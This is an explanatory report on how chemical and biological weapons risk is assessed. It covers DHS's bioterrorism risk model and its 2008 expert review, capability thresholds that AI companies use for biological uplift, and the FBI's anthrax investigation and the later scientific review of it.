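# AI and chemical and biological weapons risk: how misuse is assessed and how capability thresholds are set

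## How weapons risk is assessed and what an AI threshold is

Chemical weapons injure or kill through the toxic effects of chemicals. Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms, such as bacteria and viruses, or toxins that living things produce. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids member states to develop, produce or stockpile these organisms and toxins without a peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons on similar terms, requires members to destroy their stocks, and has an inspectorate to check that they do. The biological treaty has no inspectorate. Under both treaties, whether an activity is banned depends on its purpose, because many of the same materials and skills, which specialists call dual-use, also serve medicine, farming and industry.

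Treaties bind states, but governments also worry about terrorist groups and individuals. AI adds to that worry because a model that answers scientific questions well might help someone make a weapon they could not otherwise have made. Since late 2023, the leading AI companies have published rules for deciding when a model gives enough of this help to need stronger safeguards. Most of these rules use capability thresholds.

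### Risk, capability and intent

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) keeps a dictionary of risk terms so that its offices use the same words in the same way. In that *Risk Lexicon*, DHS (2010) defines risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, "as determined by its likelihood and the associated consequences". For an attack, analysts typically split the likelihood into two numbers and multiply them. In its simplest form the whole sum is then:

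risk = (chance that someone attempts an attack) × (chance that the attempt succeeds) × (consequences if it does)

The lexicon gives a worked example for the middle term. Guards fail to stop one attempt in ten, and security equipment fails to stop three in ten of those that get past them, so 3% of all attempts succeed. The expected number of attempts has to be estimated separately.

The likelihood of an attack depends on an adversary's capability and intent. Capability is the means to carry out a particular kind of attack, and intent is the desire to do so. People often have one without the other. A group may want a weapon it has no hope of making, and thousands of working scientists have relevant skills but no wish to hurt anyone.

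Intent is the harder of the two to estimate. Analysts can estimate the chance of a flood from the record of past floods, but deliberate biological attacks have been rare, and attackers can watch the defences and change their plans. Assessors therefore rely on subjective probability, a number that expresses an expert's degree of belief. They can also use break-even analysis, in which they calculate how likely an attack would have to be for a protective measure to pay for itself. If a measure costs $10 million a year and would avert a $1 billion loss, it breaks even at a 1% yearly chance of attack, and officials need only judge whether the true chance is higher or lower.

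Some assessors have left out intent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, complained in *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that official studies had long concentrated on technology, vulnerabilities and worst cases, with little attention to what real adversaries wanted or could do. It gave as an early example a 1999 list of potential biological agents from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Center conceded that this focus was understandable, because intelligence was scarce and a government has to hedge against catastrophe. But such an assessment cannot tell officials how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other dangers. The Center quoted the head of the government's counterproliferation center, who told Congress in 2006 that the key questions were "primarily not highly technical in nature".

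### How chemical and biological weapons differ for an assessor

Chemical and biological weapons differ most in their consequences. A chemical does not multiply, so the harm stays roughly in proportion to the number of people exposed. Symptoms often appear within minutes or hours, so responders soon know that something has happened. Symptoms of a disease take days or longer to appear, and the first sign may be patients turning up at different clinics. Because natural outbreaks are common, doctors and investigators also have to work out whether anyone caused this one.

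Contagion widens the range of possible outcomes enormously. With a contagious disease, the final toll depends on how people travel and how quickly health authorities react, and an assessor can easily be wrong by a large factor. It would be a mistake, though, to treat every biological weapon as a potential pandemic. As an expert committee noted in the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), many of the pathogens that weapons programmes historically developed do not readily spread from person to person. (The National Academies convene such committees to advise the US government.)

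Besides deaths, DHS measures economic losses, damage to an organisation's ability to do its job, and psychological effects, such as people being too frightened to visit hospitals. A small attack that causes few deaths can still score high on the other measures.

### Who assesses the risk in the United States

DHS studies whole classes of scenario. Its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which the department's science directorate ran when the lexicon appeared, was meant to quantify the danger so that officials could decide where to spend money. The FBI leads criminal investigations of attacks and threats inside the country, so its judgments concern particular suspects and pieces of evidence. The intelligence agencies track foreign governments and groups and supply much of what the government knows about intent.

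The US government has been reorganizing the offices that coordinate this work. According to the website Legis1, Congress used the 2026 spending law to break up the DHS Office of Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction, as the administration had wanted. Its staff, money and functions went to other parts of the department, with a coordinator to oversee them. The specialist blogger Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thought some of the moves made sense but expected a coordinator to have much less influence than the assistant secretary who used to run the office. In August 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that it would fold the core functions of its National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center into two other bodies, saying that intelligence staff elsewhere already did the same monitoring. The law establishing the center was still in the US Code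 in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *§3057 National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center*.

Much of the assessment work is classified because a full assessment combines secret information about adversaries with a list of the weakest defences, which would be useful to an attacker. Publishing proportions instead of absolute figures is a partial remedy. The DHS lexicon gives a hypothetical example of three agents with expected deaths of 10,000, 7,000 and 3,000, and converts these into shares of the total (0.5, 0.35 and 0.15). Officials can use the shares to set priorities without revealing the underlying figures. Outside readers can compare the dangers but cannot tell whether any of them is large.

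The National Academies fill part of this gap because their committees can examine the science and methods in public, where other experts can challenge them. For the 2025 report, which the Department of Defense requested, the committee reviewed published research, held three public meetings and used no classified information. The National Academies therefore described the report as a study of what the tools could do, not a threat assessment. It covers whether a kind of biological design is feasible, but not whether anyone is attempting it.

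### What AI might add

Uplift is the usual term for how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. The obvious way to measure uplift is an experiment. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes giving novices a simulated task with and without a model and comparing their success rates. If 20% succeed without the model and 30% with it, the uplift is ten percentage points.

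The choice of "other available tools" affects how much risk a new model appears to add. If developers compare each model with whatever is on the market that year, including last year's models, every release may add only a little while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. A fixed baseline, such as the online resources of a particular year, avoids this problem. But it becomes outdated, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* points out, and it can hold back a careful developer while less careful rivals release similar models anyway. Companies have not agreed on which baseline to use.

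People have long doubted that information alone is enough, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put in writing. An experienced baker can feel when dough is ready, for example, but a recipe conveys that poorly. Sceptics of AI uplift argue that a novice with perfect instructions would still lack this skill, and the Frontier Model Forum agrees that informational help may not be enough without facilities and materials. Others reply that a chatbot, unlike a recipe, can answer follow-up questions. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) suggests testing whether a model can diagnose problems from a photograph of a participant's unfinished work, much as a supervisor would. Experiments are needed to find out how much tacit knowledge this sort of coaching can replace, which is probably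 the main point of disagreement between people who find the danger serious and people who do not.

Both general chatbots and biological design tools raise concerns about weapons risk. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude learns from many kinds of text and replies in ordinary language. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as DNA and protein sequences, and predicts or proposes molecules. AlphaFold, a well-known related tool, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. The usual worry is that chatbots could enable more people to do harm, while design tools might extend what trained scientists can do. These risks can overlap because a chatbot can operate a design tool for its user. A design is only a prediction. As the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes, someone still has to make and test the molecule,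 and it may not work.

### A capability threshold as an if-then rule

A capability threshold is a defined level of AI ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares 12 companies' policies, most of which use such thresholds. If a model reaches a threshold, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still accept the same rule, because it requires little of developers until a model reaches the threshold.

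A capability threshold begins with a description of the ability. For biology, companies have mostly settled on the ability to significantly help people with limited scientific training obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. They derive this from a threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm, with what resources, and what part AI would play. The weak point is the word "significantly", because no standard defines how much help that is and someone has to judge.

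The developer then tests the model. The ideal experiment would ask determined novices to build and release a real weapon, which nobody can do, so developers use substitutes that range from laboratory exercises with harmless materials to written questions about biology and chemistry. The inexpensive tests are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails one is therefore unlikely to manage the real task, while a pass shows little except that the developer can no longer use that test as reassurance. Results can also mislead because a model may do better with different prompts or extra tools, or may have memorised the answers. The Carnegie Endowment therefore recommends a buffer, so that safeguards take effect when tests suggest that the model is close to having the ability.

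The required response covers both misuse by users and theft of the model. Measures against misuse include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, and paying experts to try to break through these protections. The developer also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who obtains them can undo the refusal training.

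None of this measures risk in the DHS sense. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model crosses a threshold because it raises a novice's chance of completing a harmful project from 0.1% to 1%, and that success would cause 100 units of harm.

| Situation | People who try | Average chance of success | Harm if one succeeds | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10 | 0.1% | 100 | 1 |
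| Model without safeguards | 10 | 1% | 100 | 10 |
| Safeguards deny help to nine of the ten | 10 | 0.19% | 100 | 1.9 |
| No safeguards, better emergency response | 10 | 1% | 50 | 5 |
| No safeguards, more people try | 30 | 1% | 100 | 30 |
| No safeguards, nobody tries | 0 | – | 100 | 0 |

The model has the same ability in the last five rows, but the expected harm ranges from 0 to 30. The fifth row deserves attention because capability can affect intent. People who would never have attempted a hopeless project may attempt one that looks possible.

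Companies do not set their thresholds on risk directly, mostly because they lack the data to estimate it. Nuclear engineers can draw on records of how often components fail, but an AI developer has no comparable record of attempted attacks and no intelligence service to tell it who is planning one. It can, however, test what its own model is able to do. Thresholds based on those tests measure ability but not intent, the same omission that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained of in 2008. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people would use a system after its release. The best argument for capability thresholds is that severe harm of this kind might come without warning and be impossible to reverse, so a developer that waited for evidence of intent could easily act too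 late.

Companies usually make a second decision after a model crosses a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* separates the threshold from a later judgment about whether the model is acceptable to release or train further, given its safeguards and society's ability to cope. A company can therefore announce that a model has crossed a threshold and release it the same day without breaking its own rules. Whether that is reasonable depends on how well the safeguards work, which the capability test is not designed to measure.

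## The US bioterrorism risk assessment and its 2008 review

President George W. Bush issued a directive called *Biodefense for the 21st Century* in April 2004, about two and a half years after someone mailed anthrax spores to US news organisations and senators. The government was paying for vaccines, drugs and detectors against many biological agents, and officials needed a way to decide which agents to prioritise. The directive therefore called for a "continuous, formal process" of assessment, with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) producing a new assessment every two years. In January 2007, another directive told DHS to produce an integrated assessment that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

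DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006 with the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio. It also asked the National Research Council, the part of the National Academies that ran such studies, to review the method. The council convened a committee in August 2006 and published its findings in 2008 as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*. The assessment was classified, so much of what outsiders know about it comes from this review and from DHS's angry reply.

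### How the 2006 model worked

DHS took its method, probabilistic risk assessment, from the nuclear industry. Reactor accidents are usually too rare for engineers to estimate their probability by counting them, so engineers break an accident into smaller events and estimate the chance of each. They lay these out as an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever more than one thing could happen. Analysts multiply the chances along each path, as in the DHS lexicon's example of guards and security equipment, then multiply by the deaths that path would cause and add up the results for all the paths.

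The bioterrorism tree covered 28 agents and had 17 stages, arranged in the order of an attack. The committee's chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* marked five of the stages as chances for the authorities to detect or stop the plot, and the other 12 as the attackers' decisions. With several branches at each stage, the tree allowed about a billion paths. In practice the analysts ran each agent separately, and many paths ended early because the plot failed. One agent had 1,184 scenarios, and the largest of the 28 trees had 192,928. A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and would have killed tens of thousands of people or more. Each therefore added a few millionths of a death to the total expected deaths, which came from summing a great many scenarios.

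The probabilities came from experts, who gave a best estimate for each branch and some indication of the range around it. *Review of BTRA Modeling* (Washburn, 2008), an outside review that the committee printed as an appendix, examined the stage at which attackers choose an agent. The tree reached that stage in 32 situations with 28 branches each, which required 896 estimates. DHS instead asked the experts for one figure per agent, based on the "known preferences of terrorists", and used a rule to fill in the rest. Washburn, an emeritus professor of operations research at the Naval Postgraduate School, sympathised with the shortcut but thought that experts might interpret the question in different ways. Other formulas then adjusted their answers for properties such as lethality, so experts who had already allowed for lethality could not tell whether to leave it out.

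Separate models estimated the deaths in each scenario, using up to 1,000 simulated outcomes. The computer also drew 500 sets of probabilities from the experts' ranges and solved the tree for each set. From these runs DHS calculated an average for each agent and a range around it. It then normalized the figures, dividing them all by the total for the 28 agents so that the averages added up to 1. This turned expected deaths into shares of an undisclosed total. The main product was a chart that ranked the agents by their shares.

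### Attackers who change their plans

The committee's most important objection was that DHS had modelled attackers as if they were equipment. Unlike equipment, terrorists study defences and choose their attacks accordingly, which makes them what analysts call intelligent adversaries. In the 2006 model, experts set the probability of each choice in advance, and it stayed the same whatever the defender did. The National Research Council pointed out that even a discovery that completely changed the estimated effects of an agent would not have changed the probability of attackers choosing it.

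Suppose attackers can choose between two options, where option A would cause an expected loss of 50 and option B a loss of 30. If experts put the chance of A at 70% and the chance of B at 30%, the estimated loss is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 44.

Now a new defence makes A impossible. If the analysts keep the probabilities fixed, only B's term, 0.3 × 30 = 9, remains, so the defence seems to have removed about 80% of the risk. But attackers who would have used A can use B instead. If a share *s* of them switch and the rest give up, the loss is 9 + 21*s*, which reaches 30 if they all switch.

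| How attackers behave | Loss before | Loss after A is blocked | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities stay fixed | 44 | 9 | 35 |
| Half of those who preferred A switch to B, and the rest give up | 44 | 19.5 | 24.5 |
| All of those who preferred A switch to B | 44 | 30 | 14 |
| Attackers always take the most damaging option | 50 | 30 | 20 |

If the defence costs the equivalent of 25 units, officials would buy it on the first estimate and refuse it on any of the others. Fixed probabilities can also point officials at the wrong target. Suppose that the experts had reversed their percentages and thought B more likely. A would then account for 0.3 × 50 = 15 and B for 0.7 × 30 = 21. Officials with money for one defence would protect against B, and an attacker who noticed would use A and cause a loss of 50. (The same difficulty faces anyone who turns AI test scores into an estimate of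 risk, since a user whom one model refuses can try another.)

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), Parnell, Borio and three other committee members made the argument for a wider audience, using the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a comparison. They wrote that experts using the DHS method would have given a small probability to terrorists choosing the buildings that were attacked, another to their choosing aeroplanes, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker than the one about switching, because almost any specific plot is improbable in advance and a risk assessor is supposed to add up the risks from all possible plots. The method goes wrong when assessors set the probabilities without considering what the attackers want and what they can see.

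### Three ways to model an adversary

The committee described its three alternatives in another chapter, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment and Adding Risk Management*. All three calculate how attackers would behave, whereas DHS had asked experts to supply this as an input.

The alternative closest to the existing model was a decision tree. It looks like an event tree, but wherever the attackers have a choice, the computer selects the branch with the greatest expected damage. Chance still determines what they cannot control, such as whether the police find them. The committee thought DHS could convert its event tree fairly quickly and run it on commercial software.

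A more ambitious model brought in the defender's budget. The government moves first and chooses a set of defences, which are too big to hide. The attackers look at these and pick the most damaging attack that remains. The government then limits the harm with whatever it has already bought. Planners want the set of defences *d* that gives

minimum over *d* of { maximum over *a* of [ damage(*d*, *a*) − mitigation(*d*, *a*) ] }

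where *a* is the attack and mitigation is the most harm that the response can prevent. In the two-option example, blocking A leaves a loss of 30 and blocking B leaves 50, so planners with money for one defence block A, whatever the experts think the attackers prefer. The model also helps with decisions about secrecy. A response capability is worth hiding if it would change which attack does the most damage, because attackers who do not know about it may choose badly.

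The remaining model used game theory and allowed for uncertainty about the losses themselves. Analysts generate many tables of possible losses at random and count how often each decision turns out best. If A's loss could be anything from 30 to 70 and B's anything from 10 to 50, with every value equally likely, B does more damage than A in one table out of eight. Planners who compared only the averages, 50 and 30, would miss this.

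The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists. Red teaming is cheap and can expose mistaken assumptions, but officials cannot use it to work out how to divide a budget. The three models were also unfinished. The National Research Council acknowledged that any one of them might be inadequate alone, and that nobody yet knew how long the game-theory model would take to run on a problem of realistic size.

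### The defence of expert probabilities

DHS saw a draft of the review in January 2008, while checking it for classified information, and wrote a long rebuttal. On the intelligent adversary, DHS (2008) replied that its experts had already taken terrorists' aims into account. Before giving their estimates, it said, intelligence analysts had discussed how terrorists make decisions. DHS also said that committee member Stephen Pollock had agreed at a February 2007 meeting that an analyst could sum up an adversary's reasoning in a single probability.

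DHS also criticised the alternatives. A model in which attackers always choose the most damaging option assumes that they know which option that is. The US government had spent years building consequence models and still could not always predict the outcome of an attack, so a terrorist group was unlikely to do better. The group's decision depends on the damage it expects to cause, and DHS had no data on that. In the two-option example, attackers who wrongly believed B was more damaging would use B from the start, and the loss would be 30 with or without a defence against A.

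To show that specialists disagreed, DHS commissioned a technical note from Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who consulted other risk analysts and reviewed the literature. DHS concluded from it that using experts' probabilities for terrorist decisions was reasonable at best and scientifically debatable at worst. Ezell, Steven Bennett and colleagues defended probabilistic analysis in a 2010 journal article, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that the field was so new that no single method was likely to be enough, and that probabilistic analysis belonged among the methods in use. Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS, so he had an interest in the dispute. The committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, had one as well. DHS pointed out that he had been presenting the decision-tree model at conferences as the best solution.

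DHS was right that the review had been too sweeping, and the committee seems to have accepted some of this. The draft, as DHS quoted it, stated that the 2006 assessment "does not consider intelligent adversaries", which became "does not properly model" them in the published version. The draft also stated that the decision-tree model resolved all the major deficiencies, but the final text states only that it has "the potential" to do so. In the published version, the committee recommended that DHS try other models "in addition to using event trees", which is close to what Ezell and colleagues wanted.

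But this argument works only for a description of the present. An expert can give a sensible probability that attackers will choose A, given today's defences. If officials want to know what would happen if they blocked A, the expert has to give a new estimate. With thousands of conditional probabilities in the tree, DHS could hardly do this for every defence it was considering. Yet it needed those answers, because the directive had called for an assessment to guide investment. The lack of data on terrorists' beliefs is a problem for DHS's method too. An expert who puts the chance of A at 70% is also guessing what the attackers believe, and the single number makes the guess harder to see.

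### Probabilities of probabilities

The committee also thought DHS's model was more complicated than it needed to be. When experts were unsure of a probability, DHS recorded a whole distribution of possible values. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of an event is either 20% or 40% and cannot say which is more likely. The average is 30%, so if the event would cause a loss of 100, the expected loss is 30, the same as if the expert had simply answered "30%".

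The National Research Council proved that the whole distribution of possible losses, as well as the average, depends only on the mean of each outcome's uncertain probability. Washburn added the condition that the uncertain probabilities at different branching points be independent, as they were in 2006. The committee therefore advised DHS to ask experts for plain probabilities, which would have allowed an exact calculation in place of 500 random draws.

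DHS answered that it included the distributions to show leaders how uncertain the ranking was, since officials might otherwise have taken a list from 1 to 28 as settled. It also said that dropping them would save little time, because the tree took only minutes to solve and most of the computing went into the consequences. The reply was reasonable but addressed a slightly different point, since the mean is enough to calculate the risk, while the spread shows how far the answer depends on the experts' doubts. Washburn noticed, however, that the ranges on DHS's charts left out ordinary chance, such as whether an outbreak happens to grow or fade. They were therefore too narrow for a reader who wanted to know how bad an attack could be, especially with contagious diseases.

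### Repeated attacks and disease models

One part of the tree allowed for a group that keeps attacking until someone stops it. Let *p* be the chance that each further attack succeeds. After a first success, the expected total number of successful attacks is 1 / (1 − *p*), so if *p* is one half, the expected total is two. DHS had used a different formula, 1 + *p* / (1 + *p*)². The committee spotted the problem by setting *p* to 1. The expected total should then be infinite, but the formula gave 1.25. Battelle's corrected version, 1 + *p* / (1 − *p*)², was also wrong. With *p* at 0.9, the right answer is 10, but the original formula gives about 1.25 and the correction gives 91.

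This was the only mathematical error that DHS admitted. It called the mistake typographical and argued that it had no effect on the published results, because repeated attacks altered only the overall frequency of attack, which normalization cancelled out. DHS calculated that if it had reported absolute risk, the error would have changed the figures by a factor of two, not the factor of ten in the committee's illustration. A multiplier that applies equally to every agent does cancel when the analyst divides by the total, but the defence is awkward because it means the published results would have been the same however large the mistake was. The committee's more basic objection to modelling repeated attacks was that the authorities would change their defences after any real attack, so the probabilities for a second attack could not be the same as for the first. It advised DHS to drop the feature.

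DHS had its strongest case against the criticism of its disease models. To estimate deaths from contagious agents, it used a standard epidemic model that divides the population into susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered people and calculates how quickly they move between these groups. Each movement needs a rate, and detailed versions of the model need many. According to the National Research Council, the data for that much detail did not exist for any pathogen on the list. When too many rates are unknown, the model's results look precise but depend mainly on guesses.

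DHS objected that the committee had reviewed the wrong model. In 2006 it had used this type of model for only 6 of the 28 agents, and the February 2007 briefing on which the criticism seemed to rest was about plans for the 2008 version. It had also drawn its disease data from more than 2,800 articles and had government health experts check them. If DHS's account is accurate, the finding has little bearing on most of the 2006 results. It was still useful advice for 2008, because DHS was proposing to use this type of model for every agent.

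### What normalization hid

To explain the problem with normalized results, the committee imagined that the United States had invented a cheap, reliable alarm for biological agents, taught people to shelter when it sounded, and learned to impose quarantines immediately. If these measures cut expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, each agent's share of the total would stay the same. The numbers in DHS's ranking would not change either, so an official who looked only at the ranking could not tell that expected deaths had fallen.

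DHS divided its results by a total and reported them as shares. The National Research Council could not find that total, so nobody could reproduce the results or check them independently. DHS did not need to use shares to keep the underlying figures secret, because the shares were classified too. The Council guessed that DHS had wanted to make the numbers look less stark.

DHS said that it had explained the procedure in the assessment and in briefings, and that officials at the White House and in the department had asked for relative risk. It also produced an email exchange from August 2006 in which Pollock had helped its statisticians design a better measure of relative risk. The normalization could be undone simply by not dividing by the total. These points make normalization look more like a choice about presentation than a fatal flaw, but they don't make the ranking more useful for deciding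 how much to spend, because officials need absolute figures to judge whether to increase the budget for medicines or whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

### Whether officials should have used the results

The National Research Council committee advised DHS not to use the assessment "as a basis for decision making" until it had corrected the faults, and not to extend the method to chemical or radioactive weapons. The committee said the rankings were probably skewed "by a magnitude that cannot be assessed". It wanted an independent panel of senior experts to oversee the corrections. It also wanted DHS to put more effort into comparing possible defences, because ranking dangers reduces risk only if someone acts on the ranking.

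DHS objected that the same committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in an interim report in early 2007, with much the same list of improvements. The committee said it had changed its mind because it had since read the full 2006 assessment. DHS answered with security records showing that it had sent copies to the chair and another member in October 2006, before the interim report. It also mentioned a simpler scoring method that it had run alongside the event tree. That method confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities, and the committee had barely discussed it. Agreement between the two methods is some reassurance about the calculations, but less about the inputs if both relied on similar beliefs about what terrorists would do.

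On balance, DHS showed that the committee had overstated the mathematical errors and had probably misjudged the disease models, but not that officials could safely use the results to choose between defences. A rough ranking of agents that held up under two methods was probably better than nothing for decisions such as which vaccine to study first. Washburn, who had raised several of the mathematical points, was more generous than the committee. He called the work "a remarkable accomplishment" for the time available, though not yet the rigorous method the government had asked for.

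### Later versions

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *National Preparedness* (2011) that DHS issued new bioterrorism and chemical assessments in 2008 and 2010, and integrated assessments of all four kinds of weapon in 2008 and 2011. DHS planned to update them every four years from then on. Consultation had also improved since 2006. That year, the deadline had been too tight for working groups. The health department, which buys the nation's emergency medicines, saw the assessment only after DHS had drafted it. By 2011, specialists from several agencies were meeting regularly to examine the models, and a separate group of intelligence experts reviewed the data on threats.

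It is less clear how much DHS changed its modelling of attackers' choices, which was the committee's main concern. DHS said in 2008 that it had scheduled work on decision models for 2009. Parnell and colleagues thought that nothing in the 2008 version would alter the committee's findings. In GAO's 2011 description, analysts still estimated which actions an adversary was likely to pursue, partly from intelligence, and then ran millions of hypothetical attacks. That description fits a model whether or not its simulated attackers respond to new defences, and outsiders cannot check which kind DHS uses because the assessments are classified.

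Officials made limited use of the results. In *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), GAO found that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments since 2004. It also found that the assessments had directly shaped two of the department's 12 plans for responding to such attacks. For seven others, officials said they had used the assessments as background but had no documents to prove it. Planners did not use the assessments for the remaining three, and for two of those they had not known the assessments existed.

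GAO recommended written rules on when to consult the assessments, and DHS agreed. In April 2016 DHS told GAO that it had put the rules on hold indefinitely while it built new tools. It had identified 102 of its programmes that could affect the risk of terrorism with these weapons, and was trying to estimate how much each could reduce that risk, the kind of question the committee had wanted the assessment to answer eight years earlier. GAO closed its recommendation as not implemented.

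The assessment has had a clearer influence on research. GAO reported in *Biodefense* (2017), after a 2016 version of the assessment, that DHS's biodefence laboratory was using the assessment to choose its projects. Scientists there gave priority to poorly known facts that had a large effect on the estimated consequences. Their results had updated the data on eight agents since 2010. Event trees suit this task because an analyst can change one input and see how much the result changes, and because a laboratory measurement does not change when an adversary learns about it.

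DHS also continued to use relative rankings. According to a DHS web page archived in December 2020, the department started with the highest-ranked agents from its integrated assessment when deciding which threats needed new medicines.

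## The FBI's anthrax investigation and its scientific review

In autumn 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to NBC News, the *New York Post* and two US senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The FBI had to find out who had sent the letters, whereas the DHS analysts who later ranked biological agents had to estimate what unknown attackers might do.

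A forecaster can misjudge many individual scenarios and still get the total roughly right, but an American prosecutor has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a particular person committed a particular crime. A 70% chance of an attack next year would alarm any government, yet jurors who think a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should acquit. The FBI has to act long before it has enough proof to convict, since someone may be preparing an attack, so it uses a quicker and looser test to decide whether to take a threat seriously.

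### How the FBI judges a threat

The test appears in the *Terrorism Incident Law Enforcement and Investigation Annex*, which formed part of the federal government's emergency plan of December 2004. When someone threatens to use chemical, biological or similar material, the FBI and experts from other agencies judge three things:

- technical feasibility, meaning whether the person or group could obtain or produce the material
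- operational practicability, meaning whether they could use it in the way they threaten
- behavioral resolve, a psychological judgment of how likely they are to go through with it, which draws on anything they have said or written

Feasibility and practicability together make up ability, and resolve is close to what DHS calls intent. The annex gives no scores for these factors and no formula for combining them. They probably work like the factors in the DHS risk equation, where a value near zero for any one makes the whole threat small. But an investigator can also use evidence about one factor to judge another. For example, someone who has spent months and a lot of money on a project has shown some resolve as well as some ability. Someone who threatens to do something impossible probably hasn't put much effort into it, which suggests weak resolve.

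Investigators have an advantage over forecasters here, because they may have a letter to read and a suspect to interview. (An AI company that reviews a suspicious account is in a similar position, though often with only the conversation to go on.)

While the anthrax investigation was under way, FBI official Caruso described to a Senate subcommittee how the bureau assessed threats in practice (*Bioterrorism*, 2001). FBI headquarters gathered information from the scene and consulted health, farming and food agencies. If they found the threat credible, the government could mount a full federal response. If not, responders still collected the material to rule out a biological agent. By 2011, the FBI had turned this into a formal procedure called a Threat Credibility Evaluation, which brings in headquarters, laboratory specialists, local partners and the weapons coordinator from the nearest of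 its 56 field offices (Majidi, *Ten Years After 9/11 and the Anthrax Attacks*, 2011). Slides by another FBI official, Hoyt, say the evaluation covers a threat's impact as well as its credibility (*FBI Role in a WMD Event*). Presumably a doubtful threat can still justify a large response if the possible harm is great enough.

Most threats turn out to be false. In 2000 the FBI opened 257 cases involving weapons of mass destruction, including 115 about threatened biological releases. Between mid-September and early November 2001 it responded to about 7,089 suspicious letters, according to Caruso, and took an estimated 29,331 calls about suspicious packages. Investigators recovered four letters from the real attack. Responders had to treat every powder as dangerous until a laboratory showed otherwise, so a test strict enough to satisfy a court would not have helped them.

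Some of the cases in Majidi's testimony show that the ability to cause harm and the intent to do so don't always occur together. In 2006 a New York drum maker fell ill with anthrax, and investigators found the bacteria in his home, vehicle and workshop. He had caught it from contaminated animal skins and meant no harm. In 2008 someone angry about stock losses sent 65 letters containing white powder to financial institutions, some with a message that the reader would die within ten days. The sender had no weapon but pleaded guilty to making threats and hoaxes and received a 46-month sentence. A purely technical assessment would have ranked the drum maker as more worrying because he had real anthrax bacteria around him.

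Until October 2001, prosecutors had to show that someone who possessed a biological agent wanted it for an illegal purpose, which Caruso called a significant burden. Congress then made it a crime to possess certain biological materials for anything other than medical purposes or genuine research. In 2008, a relative of a man staying in a Las Vegas hotel found the poison ricin in his room. Prosecutors charged the man under this part of the criminal code, and he pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 42 months. The change lets police step in earlier, but a court can now convict someone without establishing whether they planned to do anything with the material.

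### From the letters to a flask

The anthrax investigation lasted more than eight years. The FBI and postal inspectors spent 600,000 hours on it, interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses and had help from 29 laboratories. Scientists soon identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, but that did not narrow the search much because laboratories around the world had shared the strain for research.

The FBI relied on microbial forensics, a field that barely existed at the time, which uses a microbe's genetics to work out where it came from. Scientists grew bacteria from the letters and noticed that some colonies looked different from the rest. They traced these differences to mutations and developed tests for four of them. Meanwhile, the FBI collected samples of the Ames strain from laboratories in the United States and abroad. Testing these samples for the same mutations led it to a flask labelled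 RMR-1029 at an Army research institute in Maryland.

In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the institute, had carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had died in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the evidence was never tested at trial. In its 92-page summary, quoted in Federal News Network's *One year after FBI closes Ivins case, doubts still linger*, the department claimed to have "direct evidence" that spores under Ivins's sole control were the parent material of those in the letters, along with "compelling circumstantial evidence".

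This claim requires that the spores came from the flask and that Ivins was the person who used them. Genetics can help only with the origin of the spores. Even with a perfect match, investigators would still have to show who had taken them.

### The 2011 review

In 2008 the FBI asked the National Research Council to review the science used in its anthrax investigation. The council's committee of 16 included microbiologists, two statisticians and a federal judge. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reproduces the committee's charge, which was to decide whether the FBI's techniques were reliable and properly validated, and whether the FBI had drawn appropriate scientific conclusions from them. The charge excluded any view on guilt or innocence, or on how much the science would have counted in a prosecution.

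The committee's central finding was that the available scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. It agreed that the FBI had correctly identified the Ames strain and that nobody had genetically engineered it. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in RMR-1029 but did not prove it or rule out other sources. The committee judged the link "not as conclusive as stated" in the Justice Department's summary.

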